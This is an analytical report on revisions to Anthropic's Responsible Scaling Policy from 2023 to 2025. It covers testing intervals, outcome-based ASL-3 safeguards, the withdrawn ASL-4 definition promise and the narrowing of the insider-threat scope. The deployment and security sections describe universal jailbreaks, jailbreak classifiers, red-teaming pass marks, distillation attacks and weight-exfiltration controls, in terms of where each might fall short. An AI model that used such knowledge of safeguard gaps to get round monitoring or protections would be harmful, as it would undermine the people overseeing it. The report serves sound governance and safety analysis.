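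Anthropic did not explain what had been ambiguous about the old interval. By counting the evaluations as late, it treated three months as the deadline for finishing them. In version 2.0, a new assessment becomes due after six months, and staff should "ideally" complete it and the decision that follows within about another month. If both readings are right, the longest normal gap between two finished assessments grew from three months to about seven. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold yearly progress, progress over seven months would be eightfold.

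### What outside readers said

Few outsiders wrote about the testing interval. Stein-Perlman gave it the most attention, in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. He called the new commitment weaker than the old one but thought six months "seems fine for now".

Stein-Perlman objected more to the word "routinely". Staff check the triggers in the preliminary assessment, which Anthropic promises to carry out routinely but at no fixed interval, so a model could pass the six-month mark without anyone checking. The table's figure of two assessments a year therefore assumes that staff make the preliminary check promptly. Stein-Perlman wanted a plain commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. If Anthropic was already checking promptly, that commitment would have changed little in practice, which makes its omission hard to defend on grounds of flexibility.

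Stein-Perlman also wrote that when models come closer to being dangerous and progress speeds up, people should be uncomfortable with a company that relies on tests from the past six months instead of testing the final model before release. For example, if Anthropic completes a comprehensive assessment in January and releases a new model with three times the Effective Compute in May, the new model is below both triggers and needs no further testing under version 2.0. Anthropic would rely on the January result, with whatever headroom staff left for later improvements. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that testing every final model also delays releases and gives companies a reason to hurry the tests. This is close to Anthropic's own complaint about the three-month cycle, which may be why he accepted the longer interval for now.

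Neither Stein-Perlman nor the LessWrong commenters on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* suggested that Anthropic had changed the interval because it missed a deadline. The commenters argued about the policy's flexibility in general and did not discuss the interval or the late tests. One asked why Anthropic needed more flexibility after a year in which it had presumably learned more about the risks. Anthropic had at least explained why it changed the interval, and a three-day lapse is small enough that critics could reasonably focus on other issues.

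### Version 3.0: publication dates replace testing dates

In version 3.0 Anthropic dropped the section on capability assessment, including both triggers. The new text sets the scope and timing of Risk Reports, which are public assessments of the danger from the company's models. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. Each report must include evaluations of the models it covers, so the company still has to test them. But the timetable now applies to publication and does not tie any test to a stage of training.

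Risk Reports do not accompany each new release, so separate analyses of individual models are meant to cover the time between them. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish such an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those already analysed. This second duty is a real addition, because in versions 2.0 to 2.2 Anthropic promised the public a summary only when it deployed a model. The weakness is that Anthropic attaches no number to "significantly more capable", whereas it had defined the earlier phrase "notably more capable" as a fourfold rise.

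Anthropic has since adjusted these rules several times. Version 3.1 changed which earlier models staff compare an internal model with when deciding whether a Risk Report must cover it. Version 3.3 revised the rules for the separate analyses. Version 3.4 allows a report to describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would make it easier to be thorough without having to include recent developments at short notice, much the same reason it gave for the six-month interval in 2024. The allowance can lengthen the wait for a public assessment. If a report comes out on 1 July and covers models up to 1 June, a model released on 2 June may not appear in a Risk Report until the following January, unless Anthropic considers it significantly more capable than its predecessors.

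### Why Zhu counts a partly announced weakening

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared each commitment in version 2.2 with its counterpart in version 3.0 and checked whether a reader could have learned of the change from Anthropic's published account of the revision. Zhu treats the three-to-six-month schedule of Risk Reports as the counterpart to the testing triggers. The fourfold trigger has no equivalent in version 3.0, but the calendar element survived in a new form, so the commitment was weakened and not removed.

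Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 gives the schedule for Risk Reports but does not mention that the fourfold trigger, which was half of the old rule, is gone. Zhu therefore codes the change as partly announced. Zhu had first coded it as a removal and as unannounced, but revised both judgements after repeat codings disagreed with them. The revised coding is fairer to Anthropic, which did publish the new schedule.

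Zhu's data include a close parallel. Naver, a South Korean internet company, had aimed in its 2024 framework to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if their performance rose sixfold. It dropped that clause in 2026. Zhu codes this as a weakening too, but a fully announced one, because Naver said in a press release that it was replacing its single performance-based criterion with others. One such sentence from Anthropic would have been enough for its change to count as fully announced. Anthropic had met this standard in 2024, when it gave the old interval, the new one and the reason in its changelog. It fell short again in version 3.1, where Zhu found the edit to the comparison rule in the redline, a copy with every change marked, but in neither of the written summaries that Anthropic published with it.

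Zhu calls a commitment "weakened" if it loosens in any respect, even if it tightens in another, so the label does not settle whether the whole arrangement became laxer. A public report at least every six months is in some ways more demanding than an internal assessment. As long as Effective Compute grows smoothly and by less than sixteenfold a year, the removed compute trigger would never have come first.

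The loss matters if progress jumps or accelerates. In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic gives ninefold yearly growth as an example of a baseline and 81-fold yearly growth as an example of progress at twice that rate. At 81-fold growth, the old trigger would have required a comprehensive assessment about every 3.8 months, without anyone having to decide that circumstances had changed. The current timetable would still allow six months between Risk Reports, and the public would get an analysis sooner only if Anthropic judged a model to be significantly more capable or more dangerous.

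## Safeguards described by their results instead of listed measures

Once Anthropic cannot rule out that a model is dangerous, the ASL-3 standards determine how the company must protect it. Anthropic also rewrote these standards in October 2024. Version 1.0 named many of the measures the company would take, such as keeping records of the model's use for at least 30 days. Version 2.0 mostly states what the protections must achieve and what kinds of evidence Anthropic needs to show that they achieve it. In the changelog, Anthropic said this would let it adapt its safeguards more flexibly as it learned more about risks and possible protections.

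The new style removed several things outsiders could have checked. Its effect on actual protection seems to have been smaller, because much of what version 1.0 listed was in place when Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025. But a few requirements that had little to do with style also disappeared, including a promise to make theft expensive for states.

### Four requirements in both versions

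| Requirement | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by testers | World-class experts "fail to elicit" seriously dangerous help, in "at least many dozens of hours" per topic | Realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" such help |
| Records of use | "retained for at least 30 days" | "any necessary retention of logs" |
| Repair of a newly found weakness | Prompt, "e.g. 50% of the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur" | "promptly enough" that the system does not meaningfully help an attacker |
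| Access to the weights | "indirect, via managed interfaces rather than direct downloads" | Controls expected to include "weight access minimization and monitoring" |

An auditor can easily check whether a company keeps records for 30 days. Deciding how long is "necessary" first requires an estimate of how long an attack takes. But the fixed number is not always safer. If an attacker needs the model's help for six months, a 30-day record covers only the last month of the attempt. The new wording could require Anthropic to keep records for longer than 30 days or allow it to keep them for less, and outsiders would not know which.

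Version 1.0 gave Anthropic half the time an attacker would need to cause a catastrophe to fix a weakness. If the attacker needed ten weeks of help, Anthropic would have five weeks. But version 1.0 contains no estimate of the attacker's time, so nobody outside could have worked out the deadline, and little precision was lost when "promptly enough" replaced the rule.

### The deployment standard

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. In version 1.0, Anthropic summarised its commitment as not deploying an ASL-3 model "until thorough red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe". The testers had to be specialists in the threat, working with skilled prompt writers. Under version 2.0, the test is instead what attackers with realistic access and resources could do consistently. Most real attackers are less skilled than a team of world-class experts, and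 one lucky success no longer means that the model fails.

Anthropic deliberately left out the number of hours, the testers' level of access and the pass mark. It reasoned that the right pass mark depends on other protections, such as how well it monitors use and how fast it responds to a jailbreak. This is sensible, because a weakness that lasts a day is much less dangerous than one that lasts for months. But the omission also means outsiders cannot tell beforehand which test result would keep a model off the market.

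The new test also compares the model's help with that of "other available tools", a phrase that Anthropic does not define. In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that its baseline for measuring risk should not include other companies' language models, because a dangerous rival model would not make its own acceptable. Version 2.0 keeps a fixed baseline for capabilities, the online resources of 2023, but does not apply it to the red-teaming test. A company under pressure could therefore argue that its safeguards are adequate because a competitor's model is just as helpful to attackers. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it instead measured the danger against what was already possible without large language models.

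Version 1.0 required red-teaming for cyberattacks as well as for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 2.0 requires safeguards to withstand misuse only of the capability that triggered them, and it sets no capability threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic could have kept cyberattacks in the test while moving to outcome-based requirements.

Any system open to the general public must pass red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic requires a combination of access controls and monitoring that gives "equivalent levels of assurance". It could vet users, secure their access, keep logs and prepare a response to incidents. A biologist studying a disease may need answers that the public version refuses to give. A model with its refusals removed would fail red-teaming by design, so the protection has to come from controls on its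 users.

The changelog calls this a clarification, but it also relaxed the rule. Version 1.0 applied its deployment measures to outputs produced "externally or internally", which, read literally, required red-teaming for internal use too. It already allowed special access for vetted researchers. For all internal use, including training, Anthropic promised to keep logs for at least 30 days and monitor them for misuse and for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". The ASL-3 standards in version 2.0 do not mention such attempts, which supports Stein-Perlman's observation that the new policy contained almost nothing about models acting against their developer.

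The ASL-3 standards in version 2.0 also omit a duty to share information with other AI developers. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would take part in a process for telling them about weaknesses and incidents, within legal and security limits. Protecting Anthropic's own models well cannot replace this duty, which was meant to help other developers protect theirs.

### The security standard

Version 1.0 combined an outcome with a list of measures. The outcome was that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model weights and that states could not do so "without significant expense". The list covered software, hardware, buildings, the separation of internal systems, monitoring, staff and testing.

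Version 2.0 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This standard covers politically motivated hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded more insiders. To show that it meets the standard, the company must map the threats, follow recognised security frameworks, plan audits and cover models that run on partners' systems. Anthropic also names the broad kinds of measure it expects to use, so version 2.0 does not rely on outcomes alone.

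In the changelog, Anthropic says it "clarified" which attackers are in scope. That is accurate for the ten non-state groups, which version 1.0 had also excluded, but less accurate for states. Under version 1.0, a state that targeted Anthropic was supposed to face significant expense, whereas version 2.0 requires no protection against such a state. Anthropic justified this weaker commitment by arguing that these attackers are already so capable that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully add to the harm they can do, and that further testing should confirm this. The argument may well be right.

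Anthropic also shortened the ASL-2 standard, which then applied to all its models. Version 1.0 had called for monitoring of "scaled abuse", meaning large-scale querying that extracts details of the model, and gave distillation attacks as an example. In a distillation attack, someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, copying some of the original's abilities without access to its weights. Version 2.0 drops the clause on scaled abuse but keeps most of the surrounding paragraph almost word for word. Anthropic reported the removal in the changelog, explaining that distillation "remains a concern for more capable models" but that models under ASL-2 had not reached a dangerous threshold.

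That justifies the removal from ASL-2, since if a model cannot help build a weapon, neither can a copy of it. By the same reasoning, protection against distillation belongs in ASL-3, but the new ASL-3 text does not mention it. The security standard covers only theft of the weights. The deployment standard helps somewhat, because an attacker cannot easily train a copy on answers that the original refuses to give. But version 1.0 went further at ASL-3 by limiting how much each account could use the model, which would slow anyone collecting answers on a large scale.

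### The comparison under Stein-Perlman's post

A reader of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* doubted that Anthropic would keep its original security commitments and asked whether they had changed. Stein-Perlman replied with the old and new ASL-3 security texts. He concluded that the new standard was "more vague and meta" and that Anthropic had abandoned various specifics. He thought it read like a discussion of security themes rather than a commitment to take particular steps once a model became dangerous. He also thought it was very far from passing his LeCun test of whether a policy would work at less worried companies.

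Much of this also applies to the old text. In version 1.0, Anthropic introduced its list with the words "We commit to the following security themes" and described it as a high-level preview. It promised that once the research institute RAND released a report on protecting model weights, it would publish a fuller list of the ASL-3 measures it had implemented. Stein-Perlman pointed out that RAND had published the report in May 2024 and that the fuller list had never appeared. Anthropic could have answered that it was still putting the measures in place, but the October rewrite deleted the promise.

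A commenter whom Stein-Perlman calls Ryan, most likely Ryan Greenblatt, agreed that the policy had lost specifics but thought the new text was less vague in the most important respects. It specifies which attackers Anthropic must stop and how the company should map and check the threats. He still agreed that it failed the LeCun test because its guidance on auditing was not precise enough. His reply softened Stein-Perlman's view of the vaguer safeguards.

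The commenter who went through SaferAI's criticisms under the same post concluded that the deployment standard had become slightly weaker but the security standard had not, and that both versions of the security standard were quite vague. The conclusion about the deployment standard is right. The one about the security standard overlooks the dropped promise about states, which is easy to miss because the new text is much more detailed about attackers in general.

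### What each kind of standard can do

A list of required measures is easy to audit because each item is either in place or missing. But a company can have every measure in place and still be easy to steal from, for example if it keeps its logs for 30 days but nobody reads them. A standard based on results rules this out, at least in principle, because the safeguards have to work. It also lets the company drop a measure that no longer works without first revising the policy. However, someone has to judge how a determined attacker would fare, and under version 2.0 Anthropic makes that judgement itself.

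Version 2.0 sets seven criteria for deployment and four for security, and Anthropic must document how it meets them and reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. One deployment criterion requires the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is still acceptable. A LessWrong commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called the new policy "almost maximally flexible", which is too strong a description of the safeguards. The real gap is that the criteria specify the kinds of evidence but not how much is enough.

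Anthropic could have kept a short list of minimum measures alongside the outcomes and added to it as it learned. But the company would then have had to keep using any measure that had stopped being useful until its Board approved a change. As a partial substitute, Anthropic published its planned ASL-3 safeguards on the day version 2.0 took effect. Readers could see from the plans what to expect, but they had little to hold the company to because the plans were not binding.

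### The ASL-3 report of May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied both the deployment and security standards to Claude Opus 4, and shows what outsiders can learn from this kind of commitment. For deployment, Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Making a weapon takes many difficult steps over a long time, so an attacker needs the model's help repeatedly, and a jailbreak that works only once is of limited use.

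The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate models that read questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, sensitive but permissible, and clearly harmless uses. It also runs slower checks for jailbreaks that the classifiers missed and rewards outside testers for reporting new ones. It aims to strengthen the classifiers against a newly found jailbreak within days to weeks. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The model's ordinary training to refuse still applied to those.

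Anthropic reports more than 100 new security controls. A second person must approve any access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that such large files would take a long time to steal. With made-up figures, if the weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 could leave each day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them, giving the company that long to notice. In May 2025 these limits were preliminary, and Anthropic expected to need time to make them tight enough.

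| Claim in the report | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|
| Classifiers make universal jailbreaks much harder to find | Partly, by attacking the public model or joining the reward programme |
| Four recognised security certifications | That Anthropic holds them, from the certificates |
| 5.2 per cent of employees work on security | Only whether it fits Anthropic's other statements |
| More than 100 new controls | Neither the number nor how well they work |
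| Outside experts audited the early design of the controls | Nothing, since it names no auditors and publishes no findings |
| Partners that run the models have equivalent protections | Nothing, without the partners' help |

Outsiders can check the deployment claims more easily because the public can interact with the safeguards, but a successful attack would not show that Anthropic had missed its standard. Anthropic reports that testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks and that it identified ways to fix them. Version 1.0, read strictly, required expert testers to fail, so a jailbreak that gave serious help would have delayed deployment until a new round of testing found none. Version 2.0 allows some successes, and Anthropic's report does not state an acceptable rate. For the criterion about evidence specified in advance, the report names three monitoring programmes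 but gives no figure, though it refers readers to a separate report for the full argument on deployment.

The certifications are the strongest evidence on security because they required outside audits. They show that a company's security programme is generally sound, but not that it would stop a well-funded criminal group from stealing the weights. Another commenter under Stein-Perlman's post had called version 2.0's choice of outside standards "a grab bag", with weaker standards listed beside much more demanding ones.

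The staffing share is the only figure that the security standard gives for Anthropic's own measures. Anthropic says that 5.2 per cent fulfils its commitment of roughly 5 to 10 per cent. In a company of 1,000 people, reclassifying three would bring the share below 5 per cent. A year earlier, Anthropic had said, in a statement quoted by Stein-Perlman, that around 8 per cent of staff worked in "security-adjacent areas" and that it expected the share to grow. The two counts may define the work differently, and a growing company can hire more security staff while their share falls. But the share was near the bottom of the range when the stricter standard took effect, and the report does not explain why.

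Anthropic also candidly admits that its controls had exceptions and workarounds, which it was working to reduce. Without knowing how many there were or what they affected, readers cannot tell whether they were trivial.

Much of the 2023 list reappears in the report, including approval by more than one person, restrictions on software, decoys to detect intruders and secure software development, so the list was still fairly current after twenty months. It did not include limits on outgoing data, which Anthropic considers its most distinctive control, but a company can always do more than a list requires. The report does not mention three other items on the list: searches of the premises for signs of intrusion, limits on each account's use of the model, and a dedicated internal team that attacks the company's own systems. Anthropic may have done all three, since the report covers only selected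 controls. Under version 1.0, an outsider could have asked about each one, and any "no" would have meant that Anthropic had fallen short of its own list, whereas under version 2.0 Anthropic could answer "no" to all three and still maintain that it met the standard.

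## March 2025: the promise to define the next safety level in advance

In September 2023 Anthropic had not defined any safety level above ASL-3, but it promised to define the next one before training a model that might need it. It withdrew this promise in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, and released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 less than two months later. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported the withdrawal as a quiet retreat. Anthropic disclosed it in the policy's changelog, but not on the web page that lists the versions. Whether Anthropic also broke the promise depends on training dates it has not published.

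### The 2023 commitment

In version 1.0, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and so on for each higher level. It called these promises iterative commitments. It declined to define all the future levels at once because such early definitions "would almost certainly not stand the test of time".

Anthropic set the deadline in a more exact clause, promising to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". It explained that this meant before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 evaluations. By then it had to describe the capabilities that would make a model ASL-4 and define "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close. In its 2023 announcement of the policy, Anthropic also committed to writing its ASL-4 safeguards, which it said did not exist yet, before it reached ASL-3.

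Anthropic had only early ideas about the measures for the next safety level, and the tests were still to come. Stealing the model should be prohibitively costly even for states, and the company should be able to make a positive case that the model would not try to undermine its safety measures.

The promise mattered because it meant setting the threshold before seeing the test results. Suppose a developer decides in advance that a model needs ASL-4 if it passes five of ten tasks. If the model passes six, the developer must either adopt ASL-4 or explain why the test was wrong. A developer that chooses the threshold afterwards can set it at seven, perhaps for a defensible technical reason, and outsiders will not know that it saw the result first. The people choosing the threshold may not notice that the result influenced them, especially if a finished model is ready for release.

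Tests defined early can also turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic had found when it decided that its replication test did not justify ASL-3 after all. Tests for ASL-4, written before anyone had seen an ASL-3 model, might have been even further off. But Anthropic could have revised a bad test with its Board's approval, and readers could then have compared the old test with the new one.

### What version 2.1 put in its place

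Anthropic announced in the changelog to version 2.1 that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to have the next level's evaluations ready when it develops models at the current level. The statement applies to ASL-4 and every level above it. Instead, Anthropic made a general commitment to reconsider its whole list of Capability Thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

| | 2023 commitment | Version 2.1 |
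|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic must define | The capabilities and warning-sign tests for the next level | Any further thresholds for which the new safeguards would be insufficient |
| When | Before training continues past the current level's trigger | While it upgrades the safeguards |
| When it must describe the next safeguards | Before it reaches ASL-3, according to the 2023 announcement | Before it trains or deploys a model that reaches the threshold in question |

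The new duty is broader in one respect, because a review of the whole list could add a threshold for a danger nobody had foreseen, whereas the old promise concerned only the next level up. But the new duty applies later, when Anthropic already has a model that needs stronger safeguards, or for which it cannot rule out the need. It also covers thresholds but not tests, so Anthropic can fulfil it without saying which test result would show that a model had reached a threshold.

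Anthropic's reason was that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so tying them to ASL numbers would add needless complexity. In version 1.0, a level applied to a model as a whole. Since version 2.0, each kind of danger has had its own thresholds, and version 2.1 added CBRN-4 and split the AI research threshold in two. The number in a threshold's name does not always match the level of safeguards that the threshold requires.

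| Threshold in version 2.1 | Safeguards attached to it |
|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards |
| CBRN-4 | Anthropic expects both ASL-4 standards and plans to describe them in a later update |
| AI R&D-4 | ASL-3 Security Standard, plus a case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard; Anthropic expects to require a similar case |

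AI R&D-4, for example, calls for ASL-3 security. The phrase "the ASL-4 evaluations" had therefore become unclear, and Anthropic had good reason to reword the promise, but it did not need to abandon it. The weapons thresholds are still ordered, since CBRN-4 describes a greater danger than CBRN-3. Anthropic could have promised to define its CBRN-4 tests before training any model beyond CBRN-3, and made a similar promise for AI research. That would have preserved the purpose of the 2023 commitment without assuming that all dangers increase together.

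A footnote still contains Anthropic's promise to describe in advance, where possible, the results that would rule out ASL-2, but there is no equivalent promise for the step from ASL-3 to ASL-4.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

On the day it released Opus 4, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 as a precaution and had "ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needs the ASL-4 Standard". Lovely published *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* the same day. He quoted the 2023 promise and pointed out that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. He paraphrased the promise as a commitment not to release an ASL-3 model until Anthropic knew what ASL-4 meant, but the detailed clause was stricter because it also restricted training.

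Anthropic's announcement was not contradictory, since a company can find that a model falls short of a threshold without having decided what it would do if the model reached it. Lovely's stronger point was that Anthropic had promised to make those decisions in advance.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and referred him to the October 2024 revision, which had changed the meaning of ASL. However, the October 2024 entry in Anthropic's changelog records that change without mentioning the promise, and the decision not to maintain the promise appears under March 2025.

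Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, then repeated the story in harsher terms on the LessWrong and Effective Altruism forums. He wrote that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without defining ASL-4 and had quietly withdrawn the commitment that stood in its way. He concluded that nobody could trust the company's commitments when they conflicted with its commercial interests.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic and posts in a personal capacity, replied, "This is false." He said the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds as CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for both before release, found it had reached neither, and described the evaluations in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

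Hubinger was right that the thresholds existed. Version 2.1 even gives a working definition of CBRN-4, under which the model would enable a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. But his second example, AI R&D-4, was a poor one because it requires only ASL-3 security. After another commenter pointed this out, someone on Anthropic's side, apparently Hubinger again, conceded that the terminology was confusing but maintained that Anthropic had not dropped ASL-4 and that both thresholds would require further protections. For AI R&D-4, the further protection is the case about misaligned goals, which resembles part of the 2023 sketch of ASL-4.

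Lovely answered that thresholds were only part of what Anthropic had promised. The 2023 text also called for warning-sign evaluations before training, and version 2.2, then in force, contained neither these nor the ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic had written that it would explain the standards for CBRN-4 in a future update. It had described ASL-4 security for AI R&D-5 in a single clause, as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Lovely added that he meant the policy had changed since 2023, not that Anthropic had dropped ASL-4. Anthropic had meanwhile contacted him to make the same point about thresholds, and he added its response and his answer to the article.

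Lovely describes the text correctly. A threshold describes a dangerous ability, and an evaluation tests whether a model has it. For CBRN-4, an evaluation would have to specify what the biologists are asked to do, how much the model may help them and which result counts as coming close to a state programme. According to Hubinger, Anthropic had such tests by the time it released Opus 4. But readers of the policy could not see them beforehand, so they could not tell whether Anthropic had settled on the tests before it knew how the model performed. There is no evidence that Anthropic fitted the tests to the results.

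Samin apologised and retracted his post on LessWrong, and later also apologised on the Effective Altruism Forum. He explained that he had relied on Lovely's report and had seen no mention of ASL-4 when he skimmed the policy's table of contents. He also recalled that the original commitment covered thresholds, not safeguards. This conceded too much, because the 2023 policy had promised tests and the 2023 announcement had promised safeguards too.

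Another reader objected that thresholds were "pretty meaningless" without at least a high-level standard. This goes too far, because under version 2.1 Anthropic must describe the safeguards before it trains or deploys a model that reaches the threshold. But that deadline falls just when the company most wants to proceed. Version 2.2 did not include the update with details of ASL-4, and in version 3.0 Anthropic stopped listing such controls in advance.

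### Where Anthropic disclosed the removal

Samin had also claimed that Anthropic "basically" told nobody about the change. He said the changelog on its website mentioned the new commitment but not the removal of the old one.

He was right about the website. Anthropic reports there that it has "adopted a general commitment" to re-evaluate its thresholds. The entry describes this as an addition and gives no sign that it replaced anything. The page also has no redline for version 2.1, although it has redlines for version 2.2 and for each of the four amendments to version 3.0.

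The policy's changelog is different. Two files labelled version 2.1 survive from early April 2025, and both contain the same statement from Anthropic about the removal.

| Published account | New commitment | Removal of the old one | Changelog listed in the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1, file of 1 April 2025 | Stated | Stated, with the reason | Yes |
| Version 2.1, file of 2 April 2025 | Stated | Stated, with the reason | No |
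| Web page entry for 31 March 2025 | Stated | Not mentioned | Does not apply |

The date of the first file matters because a company could in principle replace a document to add an awkward disclosure after someone complained. The policy included the statement by 1 April, the day after version 2.1 took effect and well before Lovely's article. In an appendix on files that developers replaced without changing the version label, Zhu reports that the two copies differ only in the contents line for the changelog. In fact they have other small differences, including page numbers in the contents list and a stray link to a Google document in the earlier file, but none affects a commitment.

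Among nine such replaced files from several developers, Zhu found two material changes, both in Meta's framework. Meta had narrowed the range of models the framework covered and changed the condition under which it would not release a model. Anthropic's replacement of version 2.1 had no comparable effect, though it made the changelog slightly harder to find. The statement about the removal is on the last page, and the later file's contents list does not mention the changelog.

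Lovely corrected his article after publication to say that a redline linked on Anthropic's page discussed the change. This was probably the redline for version 2.2, which would reprint the earlier changelog entries. A commenter asked him to also state clearly that Anthropic had put the removal in its changelog, "albeit not so explicitly on their website", which is the most accurate description anyone gave in the dispute.

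The claim that Anthropic hid the change is therefore wrong, but the complaint about poor disclosure is still valid. Anthropic had committed to recording any differences from the previous version in a changelog, and it did so for this change. Under Zhu's coding rules, the removal would count as announced because Anthropic named the commitment in the changelog and wrote that it no longer maintains it. The web page alone would not have been enough. Zhu did not trace the revision from version 2.0 to 2.1, so the study's figures do not include this case.

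### Whether Anthropic broke the promise

Releasing Opus 4 did not break the promise, because Anthropic had already withdrawn it. The company could only have broken it during training, by continuing past a point where it had promised to stop. That would have happened if Opus 4 passed the ASL-3 trigger before 31 March 2025, while Anthropic had still not defined its ASL-4 tests. Anthropic has not said when the model passed the trigger. It may also have defined the tests internally by then, and the clauses that Lovely quoted do not require it to publish them.

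A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested another defence, that perhaps Anthropic had not yet trained an ASL-3 model, because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, only that it could not rule this out. This argument is weak because the 2023 deadline depended on when the evaluations triggered, not on a final verdict about the model. Anthropic's later policy also treats a model as past the threshold when the company cannot show otherwise.

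Anthropic withdrew the promise shortly before releasing Opus 4, the first model for which it would have mattered. The available evidence does not establish a breach, but for anyone who relied on the promise, withdrawing it may have been little different from breaking it. A LessWrong commenter asked whether the 2023 policy had been a binding commitment, which it would be bad to break, or the company's best plan at the time, which it could reasonably improve. Lovely answered that Anthropic had chosen the word "commit" and could have used another if it was unsure of meeting that standard. He considered the change "small potatoes" beside the conduct of other AI companies, but objected that commitments are not worth much if the company that makes them can change them.

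Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company could update its policy at any time, saying that changes need the Board's approval, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely doubted that this was a strong check. TIME had reported that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors in all. He also wanted Anthropic to flag more clearly any change important enough to need the Trust's approval, although the policy only requires Anthropic to consult the Trust.

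The process prevents a single executive from rewriting the policy alone, but the company can still withdraw a promise just before it has to keep it. Anthropic must publish a new version before the changes take effect, but version 2.1 sets no minimum notice period, so a day would be enough. A notice period of several months would have left the 2023 promise in force when Anthropic released Opus 4.

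## May 2025: insiders removed from the security standard before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of people whom its ASL-3 Security Standard has to stop from stealing a model. The standard had covered most of the risk from Anthropic's own employees, but version 2.2 of the policy excluded anyone who could get access to the computer systems that handle model weights. Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, was the first model Anthropic protected under the standard. The next day, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that Anthropic's reasons for the change were weak, and that the timing suggested the company might have been out of compliance before it changed the rule. Six months later another dispute began over whether the exclusion also covers people at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models.

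### The old and new footnotes

In both 2025 amendments, Anthropic lists "internal employees" among the possible thieves the standard must guard against and qualifies the term in a footnote. In May, Anthropic changed the footnote but not the list.

| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic promises to mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
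| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Has "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that process model weights" |
| When Anthropic will strengthen these protections | While preparing for ASL-4 | While preparing for "higher security levels" |

Version 2.1 excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Version 2.2 excludes insiders who meet either condition. This changed little for insiders compromised by a state, because the main text of version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic by compromising its staff. The important change is that version 2.2 also excludes highly sophisticated insiders who act for themselves, for a criminal group or for a competitor.

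Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access to the model weights, although the word normally describes skill. A new engineer who knows nothing about security counts as sophisticated if his job gives him access, while an expert hacker in the accounts department who lacks access is a basic insider. The company can look up who has access, whereas skill is hard to measure. But the label makes the excluded group sound small and unusual, when it consists of the people whose ordinary work involves the weights.

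The two definitions also overlap. A basic insider "does not have" access and a sophisticated insider "can request" it, so an employee who could request access but never has fits both. In non-binding plans published in October 2024, Anthropic intended to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access that required a justification and a colleague's approval. If it carried out that plan, most people who work with the weights must request access, and the size of the excluded group depends on who is allowed to do so.

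Anthropic disclosed this change more clearly than its March change. Its policy page gives both the old and new exclusions and links to a redline, and the changelog gives the reasons. Anthropic also calls the edit "a minor revision" on the page, a description that Greenblatt disputed.

### Anthropic's two reasons

Anthropic argues that the dangers for which it requires ASL-3 security do not justify protection against these insiders. It makes the case separately for each of the two thresholds that trigger the standard.

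For CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons, Anthropic worries that large numbers of users could reach a model without its safeguards. It thinks a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft, and that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft does not significantly affect the risk.

This is a reasonable account of where most of the danger lies. Thousands of people can use a jailbreak the day it becomes public, whereas a thief also needs expensive hardware to run a large model. But the number of potential thieves affects only how likely a theft is, not how many people end up with the model. If one thief publishes the weights, anyone can get an unguarded copy, and Anthropic cannot fix that in days or weeks, as it can with a jailbreak. The company also gave no figure for the "relatively small number".

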